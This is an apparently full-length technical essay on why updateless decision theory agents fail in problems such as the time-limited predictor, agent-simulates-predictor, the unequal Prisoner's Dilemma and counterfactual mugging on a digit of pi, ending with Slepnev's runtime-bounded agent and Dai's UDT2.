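| Always pays, under either test | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
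| Calculates the digit; Omega tells a copy that it is even | $0 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Calculates the digit; Omega edits the calculation | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Long deliberation therefore does harm only if Omega's test interferes with the deliberation. A commenter objected that "what the agent would do if the digit were even" has no objective answer, since it depends on how Omega edits the code. The commenter also asked whether Nesov would pay if Omega used the number 0 instead of a digit of pi. Nesov replied that a fact about such a basic number would be harder to edit because it affects much more of an agent's reasoning, but he thought the idea still applied.

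One proposal in the comments on Slepnev's post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) was for Omega to compare the lengths of proofs. If the digit is odd, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both true, because their premise is false. Omega would go by whichever statement has the shorter proof. An objector asked why an agent should lose the reward merely because the digit has a very short proof. In that case, the agent would have no way to make "the agent pays" the easier statement to prove.

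Dai later suggested that Nesov's bet might concern an agent's uncertainty about its own code. An agent whose calculation returns "even" cannot tell whether the digit is even or the agent itself is the edited copy, so it should act as if it did not know the digit, and pay. It would not have to believe that the digit could have been different. Dai thought UDT1 could handle the bet this way, though he hadn't worked out the details.

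### The case for paying

Slepnev's argument for paying starts from an AI that has to write its own successor.

1. The AI cannot calculate the millionth digit of pi. It has to write a program, P, that will face the bet with as much computing power as it needs. The AI receives whatever P wins.
2. For this bet, the AI only has to decide whether P pays when Omega asks.
3. That decision is equivalent to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI considers both equally likely, so it accepts.
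4. P must therefore pay even if the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

A faster copy of the same UDT agent would calculate the digit and refuse, so the AI would not choose it as a successor. In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), Slepnev described this as a kind of inconsistency. UDT was supposed to make precommitment unnecessary, yet an agent that expects to become faster has a reason to precommit.

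Dai had raised the same difficulty with larger stakes in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012). An agent that wants only paperclips controls a universe that can produce 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. Omega gave it control because the millionth digit of pi is odd, which the agent has checked. If the digit had been even, an agent that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could produce 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. The staples agent now asks for control, arguing that both agents would have agreed to swap before they knew the digit. The swap would have given each an even chance of 10^20 of what it wanted instead of an even chance of 10^10.

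### The case against paying

Nesov, who had defended paying in 2009, argued against the swap. A coin toss tells an agent which of two outcomes it is in, and both still count when it evaluates its policy, whereas a calculation can show that one outcome was never possible and so has no value. Both agents can calculate the digit and use the result when they choose a joint strategy. The staples agent has nothing to offer, so the paperclips agent should keep control.

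Dai asked Nesov to consider an agent that does not yet know the digit and can replace itself with one that will honour the swap. The replacement seems worth making. Nesov wavered and finally said he did not know the right decision. He found it strange that learning the digit lowers what the agents can expect whichever way it turns out, and compared this to Drescher's problem. Dai agreed that the two were similar but thought the right choice was clearer in Drescher's problem.

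The two sides are partly answering different questions. Slepnev's argument shows which program an agent should write before it knows the digit, but not that an agent which already knows the digit, and never had the chance to bind itself, should act as if it had bound itself. One participant in the 2012 discussion thought that fixed weights for mathematical possibilities were probably right for deciding what kind of AI to write, but that Dai was asking the harder question of which decision theory to follow oneself.

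The principle behind paying also needs a limit. Dai asked whether, if an agent should honour the deals it would have made before knowing the millionth digit of pi, it should also honour the deals it would have made before knowing that 1 + 1 = 2.

In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024), Abram Demski considers an Omega that returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which a simulated agent gave up the $100. The sums are the same each week, so a UDT agent keeps paying forever. After a hundred weeks, it has given up $10,000 for the sake of an outcome that didn't happen. Demski suspects that anyone still happy to pay when Omega uses a coin will feel less sure if Omega uses a digit of pi instead.

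Demski's broader complaint is that UDT may never learn from experience. Suppose an agent starts out believing it is equally likely to be on Earth or in a world where lizards richly reward agents whose policies update on what they observe. If the lizards' rewards are large enough, the agent will refuse Omega's bet when it is on Earth, however certain it becomes that it is there. Demski considers a rule under which an agent may delay updating on a fact but must eventually do so. An agent following this rule could pay Omega at first but would later stop. He does not claim that rationality requires this rule.

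Demski discusses the objection that any agent that updates has a reason to modify itself to stop updating. He replies that nobody has proved that UDT agents wouldn't modify themselves, and that an agent with very broad starting beliefs probably would. Paying for the sake of an unreal outcome makes sense only if the starting beliefs that gave it weight deserve trust.

### Choosing odds for a known fact

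An agent that ignores a mathematical fact still needs to assign it a probability. *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging*, by Garrabrant, shows that this probability should not always be one half. Omega uses the first digit of 2^(2^(2^(2^2))), which the agent knows is 2. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it is odd, Omega pays the agent $9, provided the agent would have paid if the digit were even.

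At even odds, paying loses 50 cents on average. But the first digits of such large numbers tend to follow Benford's law, under which small digits are more common and only 39.11% of first digits are even. Paying is then worth

0.6089 · 9 − 0.3911 · 10 ≈ 1.57

dollars, so the agent should pay. To find this figure, it has to work out what it would have believed without knowing the digit. It also has to consider whether Omega would have offered the bet at all if the digit had been odd.

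The agent should still use the fact in some situations. If someone offers an ordinary bet on a digit of pi, it should calculate the digit and accept only if it would win. Slepnev wanted a theory in which the agent does this and still pays Omega. He and Paul Christiano proposed weighting several sets of axioms, including inconsistent ones such as PA plus a false statement about a digit of pi, and estimating consequences from random proofs in each. But with equal weights on "even" and "odd", the agent would accept the ordinary bet without calculating anything, so they had to add another of Dai's ideas, in which the agent chooses what program to run next.

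### The attempt with universal inductors

A later attempt used universal inductors. A logical inductor receives proved theorems from another process, and its probabilities are like the prices in a market where simple programs, called traders, bet on mathematical statements. A universal inductor receives no theorems, but it can imitate a logical inductor for PA or ZFC if one conditions its probabilities on the theorems of that system. *Universal inductors* expressed the hope that universal inductors would provide a better framework for logical updatelessness.

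The resulting design resembles UDT1.1, with theorems in place of observations. One part of the agent proves theorems. The other part uses the inductor's original probabilities to choose a policy that specifies an action for every list of theorems the first part might produce. The agent then applies the policy to the actual list. Since the policy comes from beliefs that do not include the theorems, the agent was supposed to pay Omega.

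The design fails because a universal inductor is uncertain about which axioms hold, but not about what programs return. A short program can print the digits of pi forever. Printing a sequence that matches pi for a very long time and then departs from it usually requires a longer program, so the inductor assigns that sequence a much lower probability. Given enough initial digits and enough running time, the inductor predicts distant digits of pi correctly without any axioms.

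*Doubts about Updatelessness* analyzes a bet on a distant binary digit of a known sequence. The agent pays $1 if the digit is 0, and receives $2 if the digit is 1 and the agent would have paid on 0. The inductor gives a small probability ε to the wrong digit.

- If the digit is 1, a policy of paying is worth 2(1 − ε) − ε = 2 − 3ε, or nearly $2. The agent adopts it.
- If the digit is 0, the same policy is worth 2ε − (1 − ε) = 3ε − 1, or nearly −$1. The agent rejects it.

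The agent therefore refuses to pay whenever Omega would actually ask for money, just as UDT1 does after a long deliberation. It chooses its policy before looking at any theorem, but the probabilities it uses already reflect the digit's value.

### Doubts about full updatelessness

*Doubts about Updatelessness* considers this the best possible outcome, provided Omega doesn't tamper with the inductor. The agent never pays for the sake of an unreal world, yet still collects the reward when the digit is 1. It loses the reward only if Omega edits its calculations, and a universal inductor has no single subroutine for Omega to edit. Some of its traders calculate the digits by standard methods, others in encrypted form or by random sampling, and others check their own work for tampering. To make them all consistently return a different digit, Omega would have to change more and more of mathematics.

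If Omega edits only the calculations it recognises, its verdict depends on how the agent calculates. Suppose the real digit is 1 and two inductors both know it. Most of the first inductor's traders calculate the digit in a form that Omega overlooks, so after the edit this inductor still expects a 1, and Omega concludes that it would pay. Omega edits most of the second inductor's traders, so that inductor expects a 0 and Omega concludes that it would refuse. As a result, only the first inductor gets the reward. The post calls the problem unfair for this reason, and compares the edited agent to an agent that has been convinced by an outsider that the moon is about to hit the earth. An agent probably cannot control what it would do with beliefs like that.

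These difficulties led the post to question whether full updatelessness is achievable, as opposed to the partial kind that comes from policy selection, which fixes a policy after a little calculation. It also argues that an agent should learn some facts before choosing its policy. Suppose an auxiliary bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the digit in Omega's bet 75% of the time. Without looking at the bit, the agent does best to pay, which is worth

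½ · 2 − ½ · 1 = 0.50

dollars. If the agent looks first, it adopts the paying policy only when the bit is 1, and earns

½ · (¾ · 2 − ¼ · 1) = 0.625.

Looking at the bit helps here because Omega keeps it at its real value when imagining the other digit. If Omega changed the bit along with the digit, the agent would do better to choose its policy without looking. This suggests that an agent should use every mathematical fact except those Omega changes.

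An agent that knows both the digit and Omega's method of editing can also modify itself to pay only when its beliefs show signs of the edit. This earns the reward without giving Omega any money, but only if Omega simulates the agent as it is after the modification. If Omega instead simulates the earlier agent with the edited digit, that agent may see the false digit before the bet begins and modify itself to refuse.

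## Do the failures have a common cause?

When Dai described the time-limited predictor in 2010, he noticed that it resembled Drescher's problem. In both, UDT1 seems to spend too long thinking before it decides. But in the message he later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, he wrote that this "might just be a superficial similarity", and he was not sure UDT1 failed for the same reason in each.

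Several of the problems were derived from others, which gives some reason to expect a common cause. Dai built both of his 2010 problems with what he called "Gary's trick", after Drescher, which converts a problem with several agents into a variant of Newcomb's problem. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, Dai said he believed Drescher had distilled his own problem from the number game, much as Newcomb's problem is a distillation of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2011 Dai also expected one revised theory, UDT2, to solve his own two problems, Drescher's problem and the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma.

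None of this settles whether the failures have a common cause. Converting a game into a prediction problem removes the other player's interest in the outcome, so the agent may lose for a different reason. A single revised theory can also contain several separate repairs, so it could fix failures that have different causes.

### Four possible causes

The simplest candidate for a common cause is *overlong running*. UDT has no rule for stopping, so the agent uses all its free ticks. If each tick past some point lowers the payoff, whatever the agent does with it, then the agent loses because it answers too late.

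Dai's comment on his two problems suggests that both have a common cause, *hidden features*. UDT1 ranks outputs and UDT1.1 ranks policies, so each treats two computations as equally good if they produce the same output or policy. But in some problems such computations receive different payoffs, because one is faster or easier to predict than the other. The agent then loses because it can't take the difference into account.

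Drescher's argument suggests a common cause, *lost dependence*. At first, the agent's estimate of some fact, such as what is in the box, depends on which choice it supposes it will make. Once it has computed the fact, it assigns it the same probability whichever choice it supposes. It therefore takes the option that is best with the fact held fixed, and loses because others foresaw that it would.

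The last candidate, *missing trust*, comes from a comment on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*. The other party reasons about the agent and acts on its conclusion, but the agent cannot prove that this reasoning is sound, so it has no proof that its choice is connected to the other party's action. It chooses as if the two were unconnected and loses the benefit of the connection.

One of these features is the cause of a failure only if it is present and the agent does better when it is removed and the rest of the problem stays the same. This test gives the following results for the six cases.

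| Case | Overlong running | Hidden features | Lost dependence | Missing trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-limited predictor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Million boxes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Agent simulates predictor | No | No | Yes | No |
| Unequal Prisoner's Dilemma | No | Present, but the failure survives without them | Yes | No |
| Number game | No | Yes | Yes, if the human can tell | No |
| Mathematical bet | No | Yes, if Omega edits the calculation | In part | No |

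### Do the ticks themselves do harm?

We can separate the effect of the ticks from the effect of what the agent calculates in them by imagining an agent that decides early and then idles until its budget runs out. If the ticks themselves do harm, this agent should do badly.

With the time-limited predictor, it does, because the deadline passes while it waits.

In Drescher's problem, waiting does no harm, because the predictor in the formal model needs only a short proof that the agent will one-box, and a program that counts to an enormous number before returning 1 is still easy to analyse. The failure also occurs in settings without time steps, such as the version in *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* where the agent and the predictor both have oracles.

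The same holds for the other player in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If B chose its move using the reasoning it shares with A and then idled for the rest of its budget, A could see that the idling made no difference. How long an agent waits before writing down its number or paying Omega doesn't matter either.

One could reasonably argue that running longer does harm only through what the agent calculates in the extra time. The common cause would then be lost dependence rather than running too long.

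The million boxes case counts more directly against overlong running as the common cause, because stopping early doesn't help there. UDT1's expected payoff is zero whether it runs for a short or a long time, so V(t), its expected payoff with t free ticks, never falls as t grows. Strictly speaking, then, longer deliberation does no harm in this case. If anything, the agent calculates too little, since only a longer calculation could keep Omega from predicting its choice.

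The million-boxes case still belongs with the others, because UDT1 earns less in it than another available program would. It also rules out one easy answer to Dai's question, that UDT1 only needs to learn when to stop.

### Does the payoff depend on more than the output?

One can find hidden features by looking for two programs that return the same output but earn different amounts. With the time-limited predictor, one such pair is a program that returns "one box" before the deadline and another that returns it after. If Omega instead ran every simulation to its end, this would be the standard Newcomb's problem, and UDT1 would get the million.

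In the problem with a million boxes, two programs might both take box 738,201. The one that follows a rule Omega can work out gets nothing, while the one that gets the number from a calculation too long for Omega to complete almost certainly gets the million. If Omega could foresee the result of every calculation, every program would get nothing, so UDT1 would no longer do worse than its rivals.

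The "agent simulates predictor" problem is harder to judge. Drescher's predictor relies on what it knows about the agent's decision theory and computing power, neither of which is an output of the agent. Likewise, in the formal model, a program can lose the million because it is too convoluted for the predictor to analyse.

The UDT agent loses because the predictor correctly foresees that it will two-box. The agent's decision theory and computing power affect the prediction only by determining what the agent will return.

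If the agent carries out its entire calculation and only its final output changes, from "two boxes" to "one box", it gains $999,000 in the formal model of Drescher's problem but loses $1,000 with the time-limited predictor.

UDT1 therefore returns the better of the two outputs in Dai's problem, and the harm comes from the time it took. In Drescher's problem, it returns the worse output. The similarity Dai noticed is indeed superficial, at least between these two problems.

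Hidden features can also do harm without a deadline. *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* criticises modelling an imperfect predictor as equally accurate about every agent. A real predictor will foresee some algorithms better than others, and an agent may benefit from being one that is easy to foresee. Suppose that a predictor foresees one-boxing with probability 0.99 if the agent uses a short, simple calculation, but only 0.6 if it uses a long one. The agent one-boxes either way. It averages $990,000 after the short calculation and $600,000 after the long one, so the longer deliberation costs it $390,000, even though it never missed a deadline or computed the prediction.

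The post also imagines agents that want to eliminate anyone they can't predict. A commenter replied that an agent could fix its policy so early that even a predictor with little computing power could predict it. If so, fixing a policy early, which keeps an agent from acting on a computed prediction, could also make it predictable. But the two benefits would still be separate, because an agent might fix a policy early and then take so long to carry it out that it missed the time-limited predictor's deadline.

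### When the other party has a stake

In the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, two versions of B can earn different amounts even though both cooperate. A defects against a B that always cooperates, which leaves B with nothing, but cooperates with a B that provably copies A's move. So A responds to how B arrives at its move as well as to the move itself.

But B fails even without these hidden features. Suppose a predictor with no stake in the game replaces A and cooperates exactly when it foresees that B will cooperate. A version of B that predictably cooperates now gets 2, and one that predictably defects gets 1. A UDT agent in B's position still calculates the predictor's move, holds it fixed and defects, so it gets 1.

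What B would have to do instead does depend on whether it faces the predictor or A. Against the predictor, B could calculate the move, ignore the result and cooperate, just as an agent in Drescher's problem can ignore the prediction and take one box. Against A, ignoring the result would leave B open to exploitation, so B has to make its move depend on A's. Gary's trick leaves this out, because a predictor that only wants to be right has no reason to exploit an agent that cooperates unconditionally.

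In the number game, by contrast, the human's advantage comes entirely from a hidden feature, the agent's rule for answering. The human writes 9 because of this rule. If the human's number could depend only on the number the agent writes, the human would have no special reason to prefer 9 to 5.

The hidden feature here is partly the agent's reputation, since the human knows only that UDT agents predict well. A commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* compared this to a more familiar result in game theory, that a player can be worse off when others know it has more options. Being known to predict well can hurt a player in the same way, because the other player can count on the predictor to accommodate them.

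In the mathematical bet, whether the failure occurs depends on how Omega tests the agent. If Omega only tells a copy that the digit is even, calculating the digit does no harm, so there is no failure. If Omega edits the result of the calculation, agents with the same policy can receive different payoffs, depending on how they arrive at the digit. The failure occurs only under the second test, and so only where there are hidden features.

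### Does the agent lose by learning a fact?

Lost dependence describes the failures in Drescher's problem and the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma exactly. In both, when the agent computes the other party's action, it removes the dependence that favoured one-boxing or cooperating. An agent that avoided the computation, or didn't use the result to remove that dependence, would do better, provided the other party could tell that it would act this way.

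With the time-limited predictor, the agent can also work out before choosing that the box is empty, but it does so after tick 10^100, when the money is already lost. Learning this can then only help, because the agent knows to take both boxes.

In the problem with a million boxes, the agent would want to learn what Omega predicted, because it could then take any other box and collect the million. It fails because it can't find out and keeps believing that Omega's prediction depends on its choice. This belief makes every box look worthless to it.

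In the number game, the agent learns that the human has written 9 and from then on treats the 9 as fixed. This hurts the agent if the human can recognise an agent that always writes 5, because the human would then write 5 as well. But if the human knows only the reputation of UDT agents, ignoring the 9 doesn't help the individual agent. Its position was already bad before it began to think, as with the empty box after the deadline.

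The mathematical bet fits only half of the description. The agent learns the digit before choosing, but it never thought that the digit depended on whether it paid. To compare the two cases, let F stand for the unknown fact and u(a, F) for the payoff from choice a when F holds. The value of a is

EU(a) = Σ P(F | a) · u(a, F),

where the sum runs over the possible values of F. In Drescher's problem, F is the content of the box, and the agent's choice affects P(F | a). In the bet, F is the digit, and P(F | a) is the same whether or not the agent pays. The choice has its good effect through u instead, because paying earns $10,000 when the digit is odd and refusing earns nothing. After the calculation, the probability of an odd digit is 0, and the only term that favoured paying drops out of the sum.

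In the bet, the calculation removes a possibility rather than a dependence. The proposed cause can be widened to include both if we say that the agent does harm by calculating away a possibility in which its choice would have benefited it. That possibility is a full box in Drescher's problem and an A that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The wider version covers these two problems, the bet, and the number game when the human can tell. It is close to Dai's description of UDT1.1 as not being updateless about logical facts. It still does not cover the time-limited predictor, where the full box was already out of reach, or the million boxes, where the agent calculates nothing it would be better off not knowing.

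### Would it help to trust the other party?

Only the formal model of Drescher's problem gives much support to the idea that missing trust is the common cause. In that model, the agent wins when it has the stronger axioms and loses when the predictor has them. But the two versions also swap the agent's and the predictor's search power, and giving the losing agent the missing axioms alone would not stop it from two-boxing.

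*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) replaces proof search with logical inductors and shows that the problem can arise without a gap in axioms. A proof-based system can have strong axioms and little computing power, or the reverse. For logical inductors, axiom strength and computing power become a single dimension, because an inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust the results of stronger proof systems.

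One can then set up Drescher's problem so that the predictor and the agent differ only in how long they run an inductor. The agent runs its inductor for much longer. The predictor fills the box if it thinks the agent is at least 95% likely to one-box or, in another version, puts in an amount proportional to that probability. It may make mistakes at first, but if the agent settles into one-boxing or two-boxing over a series of such problems, the predictor eventually learns which. The agent can see exactly what the predictor will do. If it takes the action with the highest expected payoff after its long run, it two-boxes, just as before.

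In the other cases, more trust would not help the agent. The time-limited predictor runs an exact simulation, so the agent has no chain of reasoning to doubt. In the million-box case, a proof that Omega always predicts correctly would only confirm that no box is worth taking. B knows exactly what A will do, and the agent in the mathematical bet accepts that Omega is reliable.

Soares and Fallenstein themselves distinguish the number game from failures caused by a lack of proofs. They recognise that proof-based UDT can fail because Peano arithmetic is too weak to prove what the agent needs, and they think this is likely when others are searching for proofs about the agent. But they present the number game as a further difficulty, which remains even if the agent finds a proof for every policy. The agent can prove what each number earns against a 9, and a proof that the human had reasoned well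 would not change any of those amounts.

Slepnev attributed Drescher's problem to a different missing proof, about how much of its own computing power the agent would use. This explanation better fits the limited predictor problem, where the agent has to prove that it will finish in time. It doesn't help explain the failures in the number game or the mathematical bet.

### A broader statement

None of the four candidates covers all six cases, although each case involves hidden features, lost dependence or both. These two candidates concern something the agent's computation does besides producing an output. This suggests, more broadly, that the agent never evaluates the effects of the computation that produces its choice.

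UDT compares the possible outputs of the agent's computation, or the possible policies, but takes the computation itself as given. The agent's payoff can also depend on how long the computation takes, what it works out along the way and how easily others can analyse it. The agent fails when another available computation would have earned a higher payoff. In the six cases, the agent's computation might run past a deadline, follow a rule that Omega can read, or include a step that computes another party's action and holds it fixed.

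Other writers have described the same gap more generally. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles for agents that are part of their own environment, contrasts them with idealised agents that act on it from outside. For an idealised agent, the environment is a function that takes an action and returns a result. An embedded agent has no such function to optimise, and has to reason about itself as a physical system made of parts. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent whose hardware might overheat, and for which some actions require more computation than others. They doubt that a theory can account for the heat this computation produces if its model of the world has a single point marked "the agent's action" but leaves out the transistors that produce the action.

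The broader statement has some content, because it doesn't apply to every bad decision. An agent may misjudge what an option is worth in a problem where its calculation affects only its output, as did the agent in the earlier example that returned 2 for a payoff of 5 when it could have had 1,000. The statement also implies a kind of repair. UDT1.1 dealt with a coordination problem by having the agent choose a whole policy, and one could go further and have the agent choose its computation too.

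But this statement describes the failures more than it explains them. It fits the overheating machine as well as it fits the agent in Drescher's problem, although a machine breaking down from overwork is not paradoxical. To find out what went wrong in a particular case, one still has to ask whether the agent missed a deadline, made itself too easy to read or held a prediction fixed.

An agent can also evaluate its computation and still lose. Suppose an agent in Drescher's problem first works out that the box is empty, and only then compares the computations it might run from that point on. None of them can earn more than $1,000, so it selects one that takes both boxes. The predictor could foresee this too. The agent lost because it evaluated its computation too late. By contrast, if an agent facing the time-limited predictor began by comparing running times, it would see that an early answer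 earns more, and would give one.

The evaluation is itself a computation with effects. It uses up ticks, others may be able to predict it, and it may turn up facts that the agent would do better not to act on. Evaluating those effects first would take another computation, which would need its own evaluation, and so on. Every agent, including those that succeed, therefore has to act at some point on a computation it hasn't evaluated, so this can't be what distinguishes the agents that fail.

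It is more informative to answer Dai's question with two causes, hidden features and lost dependence, which can occur separately or together. The time-limited predictor and the million boxes involve only hidden features. In Drescher's problem and the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent fails because of lost dependence. The number game and the mathematical bet can involve both causes, if one groups lost possibilities with lost dependence.

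### A different problem at each level of computing power

These verdicts rely on comparing what different programs would earn. Demski questions how far an agent can make such comparisons about itself. Someone studying a decision problem from outside can substitute one agent for another and see what happens, so for that person the problem has what he calls a functional form, meaning that it takes a choice and returns a payoff. An agent inside the problem has only the actual situation, and it makes much less sense to ask what would have happened if that agent had acted differently.

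Demski thinks the agent can largely recover a functional form by going back to an early stage of its own computation, before it had worked out how things are, and reasoning from there. But each stage gives a different form, so there is a series of forms at different levels of processing power, with no single correct one for a theory to discover. For most of the cases above, the series looks like this.

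| Case | Options | Value after a little computation | Value after a long computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-limited predictor | One-box / two-box | $1,000,000 / $1,000 | $0 / $1,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | One-box / two-box | $990,000 / $11,000 | $0 / $1,000 |
| Unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, for B | Cooperate / defect | 2 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Mathematical bet, even digit | Pay / refuse | $4,950 / $0 | −$100 / $0 |
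| Million boxes | Any box Omega can foresee | $0 | $0 |

The first two rows are almost the same, which is probably why Dai saw a resemblance, but the values change for different reasons. With the time-limited predictor, they change because the world does. An outside observer would agree that an agent answering after the deadline gets nothing for taking one box. In Drescher's problem, only the agent's view of the problem changes. An outside observer would still value predictably one-boxing at $1,000,000, however much the agent had calculated.

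This also clarifies the dispute about whether the predictor in Drescher's problem is a rock with "two boxes" written on it. Those who think so use the late functional form, in which the prediction is settled, while their opponents use an early one or the view from outside. If Demski is right, the problem doesn't determine which form the agent should use. One could then deny that the UDT agent makes a mistake by its own standards, but it would still earn less than an agent that chooses from an earlier form.

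If the series goes on far enough, the functional form disappears. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "low" in a problem where "high" pays 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. A proof searcher looking for the program's best choice can prove that the program doesn't return "medium". The statement "if the program returns 'medium', it gets 3" is then vacuously true, and the searcher may conclude from it that "medium" is the best choice. They ask how complex a program must be to count as an agent with alternatives, and whether a rock with "low" written on it would qualify. On Demski's picture, any deterministic agent arguably looks like that rock to a reasoner with enough computing power, including a later stage of the agent itself.

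Demski is wary of theories that try to avoid this by defining a better notion of what would happen if the agent chose otherwise. He thinks the word "counterfactual" lets theorists put whatever they want the agent to believe into the definition. His own view requires less, since at each stage the agent only uses its current beliefs to work out what to expect given each choice.

An agent can also do badly by choosing from the very earliest stage. In Drescher's problem, an agent that has computed almost nothing may not yet know that the predictor is reliable. If it thinks the box is equally likely to be full whatever it does, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, so it takes both boxes. After somewhat more computation, it knows that the prediction will match its choice, so one-boxing is worth far more. After much more computation, it knows the prediction itself, so two-boxing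 is again worth $1,000 more. The agent does well only if it chooses from a stage between those two discoveries.

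## Choosing how long to think

If an agent does well only by choosing at the right stage of its calculation, it could choose the stage too. Slepnev and Dai each designed an agent that does this. Slepnev's agent proves what it will earn if it finishes within a certain time. Dai's agent, UDT2, chooses a program to become and the tick at which to become it.

### An agent that bounds its own running time

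Slepnev built his agent for the limited predictor problem, where the predictor stops its simulation after N steps. He adapted an earlier agent, described in *A model of UDT without proof limits*, that needs neither an oracle nor a fixed limit on proof length. The new agent adds its own running time to the statements it tries to prove.

1. For L = 1, 2, 3 and so on, search all proofs of up to L symbols for statements of the form "if agent() = a and runtime(agent) < g(L), then world() = u". Stop at the first L that gives at least one such proof for every action a.
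2. Search all proofs of up to f(L) symbols for a statement of the form "if runtime(agent) < g(L), then agent() ≠ a". On finding one, return a.
3. Otherwise, return the action with the largest u from step 1.

Here f is a fast-growing function such as 10^L, and g(L) is an upper bound on the agent's running time across all three steps if step 1 stops at L. Anyone can calculate this bound in advance, because L determines how many strings the agent has to check.

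In step 1, suppose N is larger than g(L). If the agent returns "one box" in fewer than g(L) steps, the predictor's simulation also finishes and returns "one box", so the payoff is $1,000,000. If the agent returns "two boxes" in that time, the payoff is $1,000. Each proof has to include the text of the world program and a comparison of g(L) with N, but not a trace of the agent's run.

A commenter asked Slepnev why the statements need to mention the running time, since the agent will obey the bound anyway. Without that premise, the agent would have to prove that it will finish in time, which would require proving that its search will soon succeed. The commenter eventually agreed that such a proof is not obviously short.

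Step 2 is another form of playing chicken. Suppose step 1 found a misleading proof that one-boxing in time yields $0. The correct proof shows that it yields $1,000,000, and together the two proofs imply that the agent will not one-box in time. If the combined proof has fewer than f(L) symbols, the agent finds it in step 2 and one-boxes in time, which makes the proved statement false. A sound proof system therefore rules out the misleading proof.

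The argument can fail if the correct proof is exponentially longer than the misleading one. Slepnev thought someone could probably construct a problem where this happens, but he had not found one among decision-determined problems. Any proof must at least include the statement it proves, so L is unlikely to be very small compared with the world program.

When the agent returns "one box" in step 3, it makes both premises true, the one about its output and the one about its running time.

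### How large the time limit must be

If f(L) = 10^L and proof length is measured in bits, step 2 has to check about 2^(10^L) strings. So g is at least doubly exponential, and the agent succeeds only if N is larger than g(L) for the proofs it needs.

Dai's limit of 10^100 ticks is far too small. It allows a search only up to 331 bits, so 10^L can be at most 331. That limits L to 2 bits, which is shorter than any proof about the world program.

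If the necessary proofs took 10,000 bits, the search would need about 2^(10^10,000) ticks. A limit of 10^(10^10,000) would be enough, and a programmer could write it in 13 characters as 10\*\*10\*\*10\*\*4. If N is instead algorithmically random, every relevant proof is longer than log N, so g(L) always exceeds N.

When N is too small, the agent keeps searching. It should eventually be able to prove, by tracing its own execution, that the deadline has passed. It then takes both boxes and gets $1,000, as UDT1 does.

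A slower f would reduce the work. In the comments on *A model of UDT without proof limits*, one reader suggested f(L) = L + 1. Another objected that two rival proofs might then differ by only a few symbols, which would be a poor reason to prefer the shorter one. Slepnev agreed that L + 1 should work in practice, and said the fast growth was mainly for reassurance and to make the agent easier to reason about. But even with L + 1, reaching proofs of 1,000 bits by exhaustive search would take about 10^302 ticks, so 10^100 would still not be enough.

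### Problems in which speed never hurts

Slepnev's agent does not compare an early answer with a late one. It answers as soon as it has finished its three steps, which is sensible only if waiting brings no advantage. He described the class of problems for which this is true. Let u(a, t) be the payoff for returning a after t ticks. The payoff depends on nothing else, and

u(a, t) ≥ u(a, t′) whenever t < t′.

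In this class of problems, returning the same answer earlier never lowers the payoff. Ordinary decision-determined problems belong to the class because their payoffs do not depend on t. The limited predictor problem belongs to it because the payoff for one-boxing falls only at the deadline, and the payoff for two-boxing never changes.

Being in the class doesn't guarantee that this agent succeeds. If every tick cost a dollar, "runtime(agent) < g(L)" would not determine an exact payoff, and step 1 would have to use statements of the form "the payoff is at least u".

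The million boxes fall outside the class for two reasons. First, the payoff depends on more than the box and the time, because an agent that idled and one that calculated can take the same box at the same tick and earn different amounts. Second, answering quickly can lower the payoff, since a quick answer is easier for Omega to foresee.

Slepnev thought a sufficiently clever program could also choose to waste time, run for an even number of steps, or use a certain amount of memory. To do so, it would need to reason about those properties of its run the way his agent reasons about its running time. His agent can't do this, and in the million-box problem it would also need to know which calculations Omega can shorten.

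### UDT2

Dai had proposed a more general repair, UDT2, in January 2011, in the message on unintentional simulation that he later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. A UDT2 agent chooses among programs it could turn itself into, rather than among outputs or policies as in UDT1. It also considers the consequences of the time it spends before changing. Dai thought agents would need both features anyway, the first to improve themselves and the second to economise on computation.

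He had no precise formulation but suggested the following procedure. Let S be the agent's original program and X its input. The mathematical intuition, M, runs continuously and refines its estimates.

1. Interrupt M at regular intervals.
2. Let t be the tick at which the current interrupt will end. For every program T, ask M what follows from the statement "S, upon input X, becomes T at time t".
3. Find the program T with the highest expected utility and return T(X).

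One of the programs is equivalent to letting M run for another period and asking again. The agent therefore decides at each interrupt whether to stop. In practice it could only compare some of the programs, because there are infinitely many.

### How both players become program K

In the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, A has 10^100 ticks and B has far more. Under UDT1, B defects once it has calculated A's move. Dai's solution uses a program K, which simulates the original A and B and cooperates if and only if both turn themselves into K within some time limit.

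1. At an early interrupt, A considers becoming K. Let r be the probability that B then becomes K in time. If B does, A gets 2. If B instead defects, K defects too and A gets 1. Becoming K is therefore worth 1 + r, compared with 1 for defecting against a B that defects in return.
2. A becomes K.
3. B may simulate A and discover this. It can then easily prove that A will defect unless B also becomes K in time. Becoming K is worth 2 to B, defecting is worth 1, and cooperating in any other way is worth nothing.
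4. B becomes K before the limit expires.
5. Each copy of K simulates both original agents, finds that both became K, and cooperates. Both players get 2.

B's simulation does no harm here because B learns only which program A became, and A's move still depends on what B becomes.

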